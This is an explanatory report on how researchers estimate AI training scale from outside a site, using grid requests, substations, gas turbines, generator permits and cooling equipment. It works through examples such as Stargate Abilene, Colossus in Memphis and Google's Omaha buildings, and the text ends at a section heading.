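# Electrical power, cooling and cluster networks as evidence of AI training scale

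## Why a large training run shows up as electricity demand

Training a large AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which run for weeks or months and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The largest training sites need as much power as a mid-sized city. Much of the equipment that supplies the electricity and removes the heat is outdoors, where it can be seen without the operator's cooperation. Researchers use it, together with permits and company statements, to estimate how much computing a site can do and how large a model its operator could train there. Getting from a row of cooling units to the size of a training run takes several conversions, each of which adds error, and the last depends on factors that satellite images can't show.

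### What a training run is

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to predict the next fragment of a text. Training is the search for parameter values that make these predictions accurate. The computer feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with what came next, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. Running the finished model to produce answers is a separate activity called inference.

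Training a model consists mainly of multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation (FLOP). The total number of FLOP used to train a model is its training compute. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations a machine does each second.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases on AI computing, listed xAI's Grok 4 in July 2026 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares this with a 2024 iPad Pro, which does about 38 trillion operations a second and would need some 400,000 years for the job. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference accelerator (a chip designed for AI arithmetic), has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, so a single H100 would need about 8,000 years. A hundred thousand of them could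 finish in a month at peak speed, but chips never run at their peak throughout, so a real run on that many chips would take longer.

Each accelerator in a training run handles part of the model or part of the batch, and at nearly every step the accelerators must exchange results before any of them can continue. Developers therefore put them close together and connect them with very fast links, called the interconnect. This is the main reason a large run tends to appear as one large electrical load in one place.

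A developer who trains a model on fewer chips for years ends up with an outdated model, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Epoch AI found that training times for 38 frontier language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but it estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile (the 90% interval is wide, from 6 to 14 months). So a developer who wants a much larger run mostly needs more chips, which use more power.

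According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that the training run for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the most common kind of accelerator) at its Stargate site in Texas. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives the newspaper's own estimate of the run's length, 90 to 120 days.

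### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and heat

Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a load of 1 MW uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) every hour. According to Epoch AI, Seattle uses around 9 million MWh a year. Dividing by the hours in a year gives an average of about 1 GW.

The same relation holds for computing. Power (megawatts) corresponds to computing speed (FLOP/s), and energy (megawatt-hours) corresponds to total computation (FLOP). A substation's megawatt rating therefore limits how fast a site can compute, but not its total computation, which also depends on how long the machines run.

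In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, based on Nvidia's data sheet for the server that houses them. Over 100 days, that is about 312,000 MWh, or about 3.5% of Seattle's yearly electricity use.

Practically all the electricity a server uses becomes heat. A motor turns some of its electricity into motion, and a battery charger stores some as chemical energy, but a processor pushes current through billions of tiny switches to produce a pattern of numbers in memory, which holds almost none of the energy used to make it. Servers drawing 130 MW therefore release about 130 MW of heat into the building.

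The heat is also concentrated. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a standard rack, holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, while racks in ordinary data centers commonly use about 10. Air cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the server rooms. The heat then has to reach the outside air (or, rarely, a river), and for most AI data centers this requires large machines around the building or on its roof.

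Those machines also use electricity, so "a 100 MW data center" can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power covers the servers, storage and networking. Facility power covers the whole site, including cooling, lighting and losses in electrical equipment. The two are usually related by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is facility energy divided by IT energy over some period. Epoch AI also uses a peak PUE, the same ratio for power capacities, and expects it to be slightly higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Google's ordinary PUE is much lower, averaging 1.09 across its data centers in 2025.

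Epoch AI has also worked out how a site built on Nvidia's GB200 design divides its power at full load. For every watt the GPUs use, the servers around them bring the total to 1.53 watts, network switches and management machines to about 1.74, and cooling and losses to 2.44, so only about 41% of the site's power reaches the GPUs. Applying the same ratios to the 130 MW above, which covers servers only, suggests a site total of roughly 180 to 210 MW. Reports of 130 MW and 200 MW for the same cluster may therefore both be correct.

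### The chain from equipment to training compute

The inference uses six quantities. Stargate Abilene, the Texas site of OpenAI and its cloud supplier Oracle, is a good example because so much evidence about it is public. The power and speed figures are Epoch AI's estimates, with site totals as of late November 2026. The chip count is Infobae's estimate of how many GPUs would fill the complex. The last row is calculated by multiplication.

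| Quantity | Stargate Abilene | What the next step requires |
|---|---|---|
| Visible equipment | Rows of chillers beside each building, a substation, gas turbines | Capacity ratings for that equipment |
| Facility power | About 147 MW per building (six sources give 139 to 190 MW) | A peak PUE |
| IT power | 824 MW for the site | The type of chip and its share of the power |
| Chips | Roughly 400,000 Nvidia GPUs | Peak speed per chip, from a data sheet |
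| Peak speed | About 1.02 million H100e, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s | Length of the run, share of the site, share of peak speed achieved |
| Training compute | At most 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days | |

H100e, short for H100-equivalents, is the number of H100s that would have the same peak 8-bit speed as a given set of chips. Analysts use it to add up or compare sites with different chips. The conversion from megawatts depends on the chip type, since newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

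Analysts start at different rows of the table depending on the evidence they have. Cooling equipment relates most directly to IT power, because IT equipment produces nearly all the heat, and Epoch AI then scales that estimate up to get facility power. A permit for backup generators is evidence of facility power. Sometimes a company announces its chip count, and analysts can then work backwards from it to check the other estimates.

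Working backwards from chip count to power also catches mistakes. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on about 100,000 of Nvidia's 72-GPU "server racks". At the 140 kilowatts per rack that Infobae assumes, that would take 14 GW, nearly the combined IT power capacity of all 96 sites that Epoch AI covers. The headline's unit, GPUs, is the right one, since 100,000 GPUs need about 1,400 racks and a little under 200 MW, well within Abilene's capacity.

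Unlike the other rows, the last row is a hypothetical figure, calculated as if every chip at Abilene worked on one model at peak speed for 100 days. It is about 35 times Grok 4's estimated training compute, and nothing suggests that anyone has done a run of that size there.

### Capacity, draw and use

Much of the confusion about AI data centers comes from mixing up what a site could run, how much power it is drawing now, and what it is computing.

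Capacity is the easiest to establish, but stated figures can be ambiguous. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a facility marketed as "100 MW of IT load", which may refer only to installed equipment or may include expansions that the operator hopes to fund later. Grid contracts also tend to overstate the power a site will use. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that operators typically contract for the theoretical maximum of the whole facility. The study calculates this maximum by assuming every server runs at its highest power, multiplying by a PUE from the worst 1% of conditions and adding 5% for component failures. A real site will rarely, if ever, reach that figure.

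Epoch AI puts data centers' average electricity consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. The 96 sites in its data have a combined facility capacity of 19.6 GW, so they would use roughly 12 to 16 GW on average. Treating capacity as consumption overstates electricity use by between a quarter and two thirds.

Neither number shows what the chips were used for. The same accelerators can run training, inference and the many smaller experiments that come before a big run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that in 2024 most of the research half went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that held in 2025, the runs that produced OpenAI's released models took less than a quarter of its computing.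 Similarly, Astra's run needed around 100,000 GPUs at Abilene, a site with room for about 400,000. The buildings came into service in stages, so the run's share of the capacity working at the time may have been higher.

Many AI supercomputers serve remote customers through cloud services, so *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns against inferring who uses a machine from where it is. SpaceXAI, which owns the Colossus sites in Memphis, now rents part of its capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it or how much of it each user has.

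A company can also use a data center for different work without changing the building. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI development by having companies move computing away from research that makes models more capable. In their illustrative example, that research falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The same chillers and substation would serve both allocations.

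So a site's power capacity is much better evidence for ruling out a large training run than for confirming one. A site with 6 MW for its servers cannot run 100,000 H100s, whatever its owner claims, since Scher and Thiergart put the power for about 5,000 of them at 6 MW. A site with 130 MW can run 100,000, but its power capacity does not show whether they are training a model.

### Why anyone works it out from outside

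Operators seldom publish their computing capacity or training compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI was the only frontier developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of electrical power: about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Even those figures are company totals that don't show how much power any one model used. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) points out that the training compute of most frontier models is often proprietary. Outsiders therefore estimate it from whatever evidence they can find. Epoch AI bases its figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's hint that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which leaves a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Its figure for Claude Opus 4 is labeled "speculative". By comparison, a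 building that anyone can photograph is fairly solid evidence. Grid planners want the same information because they have to supply the power.

Governments also have an interest in training scale because some rules and proposals set limits in FLOP. Scher and Thiergart cite the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order (since revoked) as examples of policy based on training compute as a rough proxy for risk, and ask how the United States and China might check that the other was keeping to a cap. In October 2026 a group of more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years on training new frontier models, which states would enforce by halting production of chips that can train them. Members of the group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months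 or years, and that anyone cheating would have to convince the world for all that time that the chips were doing something else, such as inference. They grant that someone training a small model on a single computer might be impossible to detect. As of November 2026, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, both the United States and China had refused to slow AI through regulation.

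Scher and Thiergart are doubtful about relying on power to find secret sites and would rather track chips from the factory onwards, partly because training a model of a given ability takes less electricity each year. They cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold a year, and that chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year. If both trends held, the electricity needed to train a model of fixed ability would fall nearly fivefold every year.

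## Grid connections, substations and generators as measures of capacity

Electricity reaches a large data center on a high-voltage transmission line. A substation at the site lowers the voltage, cables carry the power to each building, and smaller transformers lower the voltage again. Indoors, the current passes through battery-backed equipment that keeps the power on during short interruptions, then goes to the racks, where power units convert it to the low-voltage direct current that chips use. Many sites also have gas turbines, and nearly all have diesel generators in case the main supply fails.

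Grid connections, substations and generators each have a rated capacity, and some of the ratings are public. The ratings seldom match because each serves a different purpose. Developers ask for grid power years before they can use it, utilities install spare transformers, and diesel generators may cover only part of a site. The ratings are still useful to an analyst who knows whether each one is likely to overstate or understate the site's capacity.

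### Requests for grid power

A developer who wants a large connection files a request, and the grid operator studies whether its lines and power plants can serve the new load. The list of pending requests, called the interconnection queue, is often the earliest evidence of a planned site, but it includes far more capacity than will be built.

Texas is the clearest case of connection requests far exceeding existing demand. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. In *ERCOT Update*, its chief executive, Vegas (2026), told a state senate committee that large loads seeking connection totaled about 474 GW as of June 2026, about 90% of it for data centers. The state's record peak demand is a little over 90 GW, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The data center requests alone are more than 20 times the combined capacity of the 96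 sites that Epoch AI covers.

In its report for April 2026, ERCOT (2026) sorted the queue into stages. The queue then totaled 445.8 GW for connection by 2033. The descriptions below mostly follow the definitions in ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026).

| Stage | GW | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | ERCOT lacks the information to begin a review, or did not approve the load after reviewing it |
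| Under review | 93.7 | ERCOT has the studies and is checking them |
| Later planning requirements met | 22 | The project has no approval to switch on yet |
| Approved, not operating | 3.2 | The project may switch on but has not visibly done so |
| Operating | 5.9 | Sum of each project's own highest draw |

Projects already in operation made up 1.3% of the total, and many of them were not AI sites. In *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, Butler (2025) counted about 3,700 MW of cryptocurrency mining in February 2025 and 1,400 MW of data centers.

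One reason for the gap is that requesting a grid connection is cheap. Under the Texas rules that took effect in July 2026, a project must post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter the first group study, which ERCOT calls Batch Zero. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center typically costs about $30 million per megawatt of facility power, so the security is less than 0.2% of the cost of building one. Developers can also file for several sites when they intend to build on only one. Utility Dive reports that experts think a substantial part of the queue may be speculative or duplicative. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that the utility AEP Texas now requires customers to disclose overlapping requests.

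State rules have increased ERCOT's planning forecasts, which are separate from the queue. Since January 2025 ERCOT has had to accept a letter from a utility officer as evidence of future load, even if the customer has signed nothing. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) reports that the utilities' forecast of data center load in 2030 rose from 29.6 GW to 78 GW in one year, and that most of the increase was based on such letters.

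ERCOT found that data centers due to open between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the power their developers had requested, and that new large loads of all kinds opened about 220 days late on average. Among loads backed only by an officer's letter and due in 2024, 55.4% of the requested power was in service by February 2025. In its *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025), ERCOT multiplies the 49.8% and 55.4% figures, so a 100 MW data center backed only by a letter counts as 27.6 MW for planning.

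Butler's slides list 2,805 MW approved and a highest draw of 1,397 MW for data centers already operating outside the areas of city-owned and cooperative utilities. The ratio is also 49.8%, so the two figures probably come from the same data and don't corroborate each other. Some of those buildings may still have been filling with servers, in which case the share would have risen later.

By September 2026 ERCOT had sorted the requests again. According to National Law Review, it conditionally placed 66.4 GW in its top tier and 127.9 GW in a tier for further study, and left 302.2 GW out of Batch Zero. Each project in the top tier was still subject to checks. Thomas Gleeson, the chair of the state's utility commission, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

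Every large load in Texas must now go through a stability assessment five to eight months before it connects, so the assessment is a better guide to the near future. Billo (2026), in *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*, listed about 3.9 GW of large loads in that assessment with expected start dates in the last quarter of 2026, less than 1% of the queue. In August, ERCOT paused approvals for data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more, and National Law Review found no public sign by late November that the pause had ended.

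An analyst can learn little about any particular site from these totals. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 data center projects to let it publish their answers to a state audit, including energy use and location. By early December, only six had indicated that they were open to it. ERCOT will not list the projects that declined. Where a site's request is public, an analyst can treat it as a rough upper limit on the power the site will take from the grid. The site's total power could be higher, because the operator may generate some of its own.

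### Substations and transformers

Utilities build a substation only when they expect to deliver power through it, so a substation is firmer evidence than a connection request. Substations are also fairly easy to recognise in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the usual American type as a flat grey lot with steel frames, metal conductors and box-shaped transformers. Images need a resolution of about 50 centimetres per pixel or better to show these features. A switchyard looks similar but has no visible transformers, because it only reroutes power at the same voltage. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the whole substation may be indoors. Epoch AI notes that the same is often true in China, where an image may show only a rectangular building with cables coming out of it.

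Imagery shows how many transformers a site has and roughly how big they are, but their ratings usually have to come from a utility or a regulatory filing. Ratings are normally given in megavolt-amperes (MVA), the product of voltage and current. Megawatts measure only the part of that product that does work. When the current and voltage in an alternating-current system rise and fall slightly out of step, some of the current does no work but still heats the transformer. The power factor is the ratio of megawatts to MVA. It is usually about 0.95 or better for a large data center, so a 100 MVA transformer can deliver about 95 MW.

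Spare transformers cause a much larger error. Suppose a site has three 100 MVA transformers and must keep running if one fails. The other two must be able to carry the full load, which limits the site to 200 MVA, or about 190 MW. An analyst who added up all three ratings and ignored the power factor would get 300 MW, 58% too much. Substation ratings therefore tend to overstate what a site can use, except at sites that also generate their own power or are waiting for the utility to build more substations.

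xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis provides the best public test of estimating substation capacity from satellite imagery. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published an annotated satellite image that gave 8 MW for one substation and 150 MW for another that it had yet to build. A third substation appeared later, about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that its capacity was also about 150 MW. The utility's figures match this estimate. In May 2025 the utility said that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 142 MW through the new substation and 8 MW through the older one, and that another substation would add 150 MW that autumn.

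This one success came under favourable conditions, because the utility had already published a rating for a similar substation on the same site, which analysts seldom have. Another difficulty is that the 8 MW substation was there before xAI and, as a utility's substation, may have served other customers, so its rating could have been well above the share that went to the data center.

### Gas turbines

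Developers install gas turbines when the grid can't supply enough power soon enough. Electricity generated on site is behind-the-meter power, which doesn't pass through the grid's meter and so may not appear in a utility's figures. In images, the turbines are larger than backup generators, have round exhaust stacks and usually stand in rows facing the same way. Because turbines burn fuel, their operators also need air-quality permits, and the applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

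At Colossus, the number of permitted turbines understated the number on site in spring 2025 and overstated it that autumn. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs from local campaigners showed 35 by April. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

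Turbine capacity is also hard to combine with grid capacity. Adding the two counts the same load twice if the turbines only run until a substation is ready, but leaving the turbines out understates the site's power if they run alongside the grid supply. Turbine ratings usually assume mild weather, and output falls on hot days, when cooling needs are highest. An operator with no grid connection also needs spare turbines for when others are being repaired. The total rating of a site's turbines is therefore likely to exceed the load they can reliably serve, though the site may use more than they supply if it also draws from the grid. Cooling equipment helps in estimating the site's total load because it has to remove the heat whatever the source of the electricity.

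A new permit doesn't prove that power is available. Texas paused environmental permits for data centers in September 2026 and resumed them in November, while its pause on grid approvals apparently continued. Developers could get permission to install generators at sites that had no permission to draw from the grid.

### Batteries and diesel generators

Batteries have two ratings, one for power and one for stored energy. The battery projects waiting to connect to the Texas grid in June 2026 had a combined 171 GW and 410 GWh, according to Vegas, so the average project would run for about 2.4 hours at full power. The batteries inside a data center typically last only minutes, long enough for generators to start. A battery's megawatt rating may match the load it protects, but the battery doesn't increase the power a site can sustain over a month of training, because something else has to recharge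 it.

Diesel generators have been more useful. They pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air-quality permit for them, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. In images they appear as rows of plain rectangular units beside the buildings, without the fans that cooling equipment has. Operators have traditionally installed enough generators to carry the whole site at its peak, plus a few spares, so their total capacity was a good but slightly high estimate of facility power.

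Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than a site's peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that training programs save their progress at intervals, so after a power cut a developer only has to repeat some work, whereas a bank or hospital needs its servers running all the time. Another is that full diesel backup for a gigawatt would take more than 300 generators of 3 MW each, plus permits and fuel tanks. Some operators also use gas turbines for backup instead, so a count of diesel units understates their backup capacity.

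This matters more than the older error because it makes inspectors underestimate a site's power instead of overestimating it. A site with 150 MW of diesel generators might once have had a facility power of 140 MW. If the operator backs up only half the load, the same generators could belong to a 300 MW site. An inspector who treated backup capacity as an upper limit could wrongly rule out a site that had ample power for a training run.

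Epoch AI calls permits one of the most reliable sources on a site's future, but they go out of date when plans change. For example, construction of the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin paused in January 2025.

### Checking the estimates at Stargate Abilene

At Abilene, analysts can see almost everything described above. Epoch AI's six estimates of facility power per building range from 139 to 190 MW. Some are direct reports of capacity, and others come from its models based on cooling equipment and chips. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

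The highest estimate is 37% above the lowest, a modest spread for methods with such different starting points. The chosen value of 147 MW is well below the middle of the range, about 165 MW. It is 6% too high if the lowest estimate is right and 23% too low if the highest is right.

The six estimates may also be less independent than they look. Crusoe, the company that developed the site, published both its power capacity and its number of GPUs in a 2024 report. An estimate from the chip count and one from the stated power could both come from Crusoe, and would agree even if Crusoe's plans had changed since. The cooling equipment is more independent evidence, because anyone can count it.

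The next step is to divide by a peak PUE to get IT power. Epoch AI uses industry figures to set its defaults of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and 1.4 for other operators. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data centers, reports an average PUE of 1.44 for those of 30 MW or more, and the research firm SemiAnalysis uses 1.35 for a typical rented facility. Epoch AI's defaults give the following IT power per building at Abilene.

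| Facility power per building | IT power at peak PUE 1.2 | IT power at peak PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 139 MW (lowest estimate) | 116 MW | 99 MW |
| 147 MW (chosen) | 123 MW | 105 MW |
| 190 MW (highest estimate) | 158 MW | 136 MW |

Using a PUE of 1.2 when the correct value is 1.4 overstates IT power, and therefore the number of chips, by 17%. The opposite mistake understates both by 14%. Together, the two uncertainties widen the range to 99–158 MW per building.

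Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers is too low for the Abilene site. Read literally, the rule would apply there, because Oracle operates the site for OpenAI and Epoch AI elsewhere describes Oracle as a hyperscaler. But Epoch AI's own figures imply a higher value. The site's 824 MW of IT power is 103 MW for each of its eight buildings, and dividing 147 by 103 gives a peak PUE of about 1.43. The difference is explained by Abilene's air-cooled chillers, since Epoch AI notes that air cooling tends to need a higher peak PUE than evaporating water does. Epoch AI departs from its defaults when it has evidence of a significantly different value.

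Across eight buildings, using 1.2 instead of 1.4 changes the estimate of IT power by 140 MW, about what 100,000 H100s and their networking need. A wrong default at one site could therefore make the estimate too high or too low by the power of a whole training cluster.

An analyst who estimates the number of chips from a substation rating or a generator permit has to assume a PUE, so an error in the PUE carries over to the chip estimate. An analyst who starts from cooling equipment or a chip count needs PUE only to estimate facility power.

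Epoch AI gives 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power for the 96 sites in its data, a ratio of 1.3. This ratio partly reflects default assumptions rather than measurements, because Epoch AI often calculates one number from the other with an assumed peak PUE.

### Why sites draw less than their capacity

A site's capacity is the power it needs when every chip is working hard on the hottest day its cooling is designed to handle. Such conditions are rare, which helps explain why average draw is only 60 to 80% of capacity.

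Abilene's figures illustrate how average power can fall below capacity. A building with 105 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 has a capacity of 147 MW. Cooling needs less electricity in mild weather, so PUE might fall to 1.25. Average IT power might be 80% of its peak, because some chips are idle between jobs, waiting for data or out of service for maintenance, and even busy chips seldom draw their maximum. The whole building would then average 105 MW × 0.8 × 1.25 = 105 MW, or 71% of capacity. The 0.8 and 1.25 are illustrative, but neither is extreme.

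ERCOT's figures are for a different shortfall, between approved power and peak use. Its overview of operations for June 2026 reports that large loads with approval to switch on had a combined limit of 8,926 MW, while their individual peaks that month summed to 3,966 MW, or 44% of the limit (ERCOT, 2026). Their average draw would have been lower still. Part of the gap comes from projects that were not operating yet. The 60 to 80% range applies to capacity that operators have already installed, so applying it to approved or contracted power would give too high an answer.

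The range also matters when the evidence is energy rather than power. Suppose a utility reported that one building used a million megawatt-hours in a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 114 MW. The building's capacity could be anything from 143 MW, if it ran at 80% of capacity, to 190 MW, if it ran at 60%. This range is nearly as wide as that of Epoch AI's six estimates for a building at Abilene.

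## Cooling equipment and heat as measures of power use

A site's cooling equipment has to handle the heat from all the electricity the site uses, so analysts can use that equipment to estimate power even without grid or generator records. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group focuses on cooling because it often has little other information about power.

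Utilities and regulators publish ratings for some substations and generators, but rarely for cooling units. Analysts usually have to estimate a cooling unit's capacity from its appearance, so they first have to identify its type.

### How heat leaves the building

In a liquid-cooled building, the liquid that cools the chips transfers its heat to a separate water loop. Air still cools some of the other equipment, and indoor coils transfer the heat from that air to water too. Pumps then move the heat towards the outdoor units.

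A dry cooler is the simplest of these. Warm water flows through finned tubes while fans blow outside air over them, as in a car radiator. The water can't get colder than the air, so a dry cooler may not be enough on a hot day if the servers need cold water.

A chiller avoids that limit because it is a refrigerator. A liquid refrigerant takes heat from the water and evaporates, a compressor squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the outside air, and a condenser releases the heat. An air-cooled chiller has all these parts in one outdoor box with fans on top. Some operators keep the compressors indoors and put only the condensers, called air-cooled condensers, outside. A water-cooled chiller usually stands indoors and passes its heat to a second water loop that runs to a cooling tower.

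In a cooling tower, warm water trickles over a large surface while a fan draws air past it. A little of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so a tower that removed 100 MW entirely by evaporation would lose about 40 litres of water a second. Because moist air carries much more heat than dry air at the same temperature, a cooling tower can remove far more heat than a dry unit with fans of the same size.

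| Equipment | How the heat leaves | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Mostly as water vapour | Rectangular blocks with a few large fans |
| Air-cooled chiller | As warm air | Container-shaped boxes in rows, with many small fans |
| Dry cooler | As warm air | Rows of small fans, much like chillers |
| Air-cooled condenser | As warm air | Rows of fans, which may resemble cooling towers |
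| Water-cooled chiller | Through water, to a cooling tower | Usually indoors and out of sight |

The Federation of American Scientists found that the small fans on air-cooled chillers are generally distinguishable only in images sharper than 30 centimetres per pixel. Colossus in Memphis has both chillers and cooling towers, so an analyst has to sort the units by type before counting them.

Sources can label the same cooling equipment differently, even when it is seen close up. Epoch AI identified the 24-fan units at Stargate Abilene as air-cooled chillers. SynMax, a company that sells monitoring of energy sites, calls them dry coolers in its *Vulcan Weekly Research* but also quotes the developer, Crusoe, as saying that the heat leaves through air-cooled chillers. The type of unit affects the power estimate because a chiller's compressors use much more electricity than a dry cooler's fans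 and so raise the peak PUE.

### From fans to megawatts

To turn a picture of cooling units into a number, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others. Its inputs are features that an image can show: the type of unit, the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space that the unit takes up. Chillers and cooling towers have separate models. Epoch AI then calculates IT power, from which the peak PUE gives facility power:

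IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Servers, power supplies and lighting all give off heat, so a site's cooling capacity should fall between its IT power and its facility power.

Fans are a useful guide to how much heat cooling equipment releases. The heat a fan carries off each second is the mass of air it moves in that second, times the rise in the air's temperature, times the heat needed to warm a kilogram of air by one degree (about a kilojoule). For example, a chiller might have 24 fans, each 0.9 metres across, blowing air upwards at 8 metres a second after it has been warmed by 12 °C. Each fan would move nearly 6 kilograms of air a second and carry off about 70 kilowatts, so the whole unit would release about 1.7 MW.

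Those inputs are illustrative, but the result is realistic. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's dataset with its notes on each site, describes a New Jersey data center that the cloud company Nebius built for Microsoft. Roughly 30 air-cooled chillers there serve about 50 MW of IT power, or about 1.7 MW each.

The method has a large error because an ordinary photograph from above shows neither the fans' speed nor the air's temperature rise. If the fans in the example ran a quarter faster, the same chiller could release about 2.1 MW and would look no different.

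In an image at 30 centimetres per pixel, a 0.9-metre fan is only three pixels wide. A one-pixel mistake in its diameter could change its estimated area by more than half, so analysts do better to count small fans than to measure them. A cooling tower fan 5.5 metres across is about 18 pixels wide, and the same mistake changes its estimated area by only about 11%.

### A building in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates its cooling tower model with one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska. A close-up shows seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres in diameter. The model gives them a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

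A permit document provides a check, although it gives a water flow, 144,480 gallons per minute, rather than an amount of heat. Engineers conventionally assume that a cooling tower handles 3 gallons per minute for each ton of cooling. A cooling tower ton is 15,000 British thermal units an hour, or 4,396 watts.

144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The model's figure is 0.6% lower, a good result for a formula that uses only the type of tower and the dimensions of its fans. But both figures are nominal ratings, not measurements of the heat that Google's servers produce. The 3-gallon rule assumes that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) as it passes through the tower. If it cooled by 12 °F, the same flow would carry off about 254 MW.

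Converting cooling capacity to IT power is much less straightforward. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power, so the cooling overhead, the ratio of cooling capacity to IT power, should be between 1 and the peak PUE. With the default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, a capacity of 210.5 MW implies 175 to 210 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 79 MW for each building, less than half as much, and doesn't explain the difference.

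Google may have installed far more cooling than its servers need, perhaps as spare capacity or for hotter chips later. Epoch AI may also have evidence from chips or electrical equipment that it trusts more. The same gap appears at Google's campus in nearby Papillion, which, according to Globaia, also has buildings with seven towers each and the same 79 MW. Applying the general formula to the towers alone would give an estimate for each building of more than twice the IT power in the dataset.

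### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI reports three measures of accuracy. It obtained the true cooling capacity of two sites (Omaha is presumably one of them), and its estimates there were nearly perfect. At other sites it compared the model with another reference value, such as an estimate of IT power based on the number of chips, and the predictions fell between 77% and 118% of that value. More generally, it claims that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 100 MW, there would then be an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW.

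Epoch AI initially found larger errors, then tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. Models usually fit the cases they were tuned on better than new ones, so the range of 77% to 118% is probably too narrow for a building outside the reference data, and the factor of 1.4 is safer. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so the true errors could be larger or smaller than they appear in the comparison.

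In principle, the error could reach a factor of two in either direction, because manufacturers' specifications show that the same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how the operator runs it. An earlier version of the methodology, quoted by 404 Media, attributed this range to fan speed. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says that combining imagery with permits and hardware specifications lets the group estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". Estimates based on cooling equipment alone have much wider margins. The Federation of American Scientists reports Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus as roughly 200 to 500 MW and calls them consistent with the site's published 300 MW, but that range is also consistent with a site half or two-thirds larger. An estimate of 1 GW with an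 error factor of 1.4 runs from about 710 MW to 1.4 GW, a spread several times the power of a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

### Equipment that misleads

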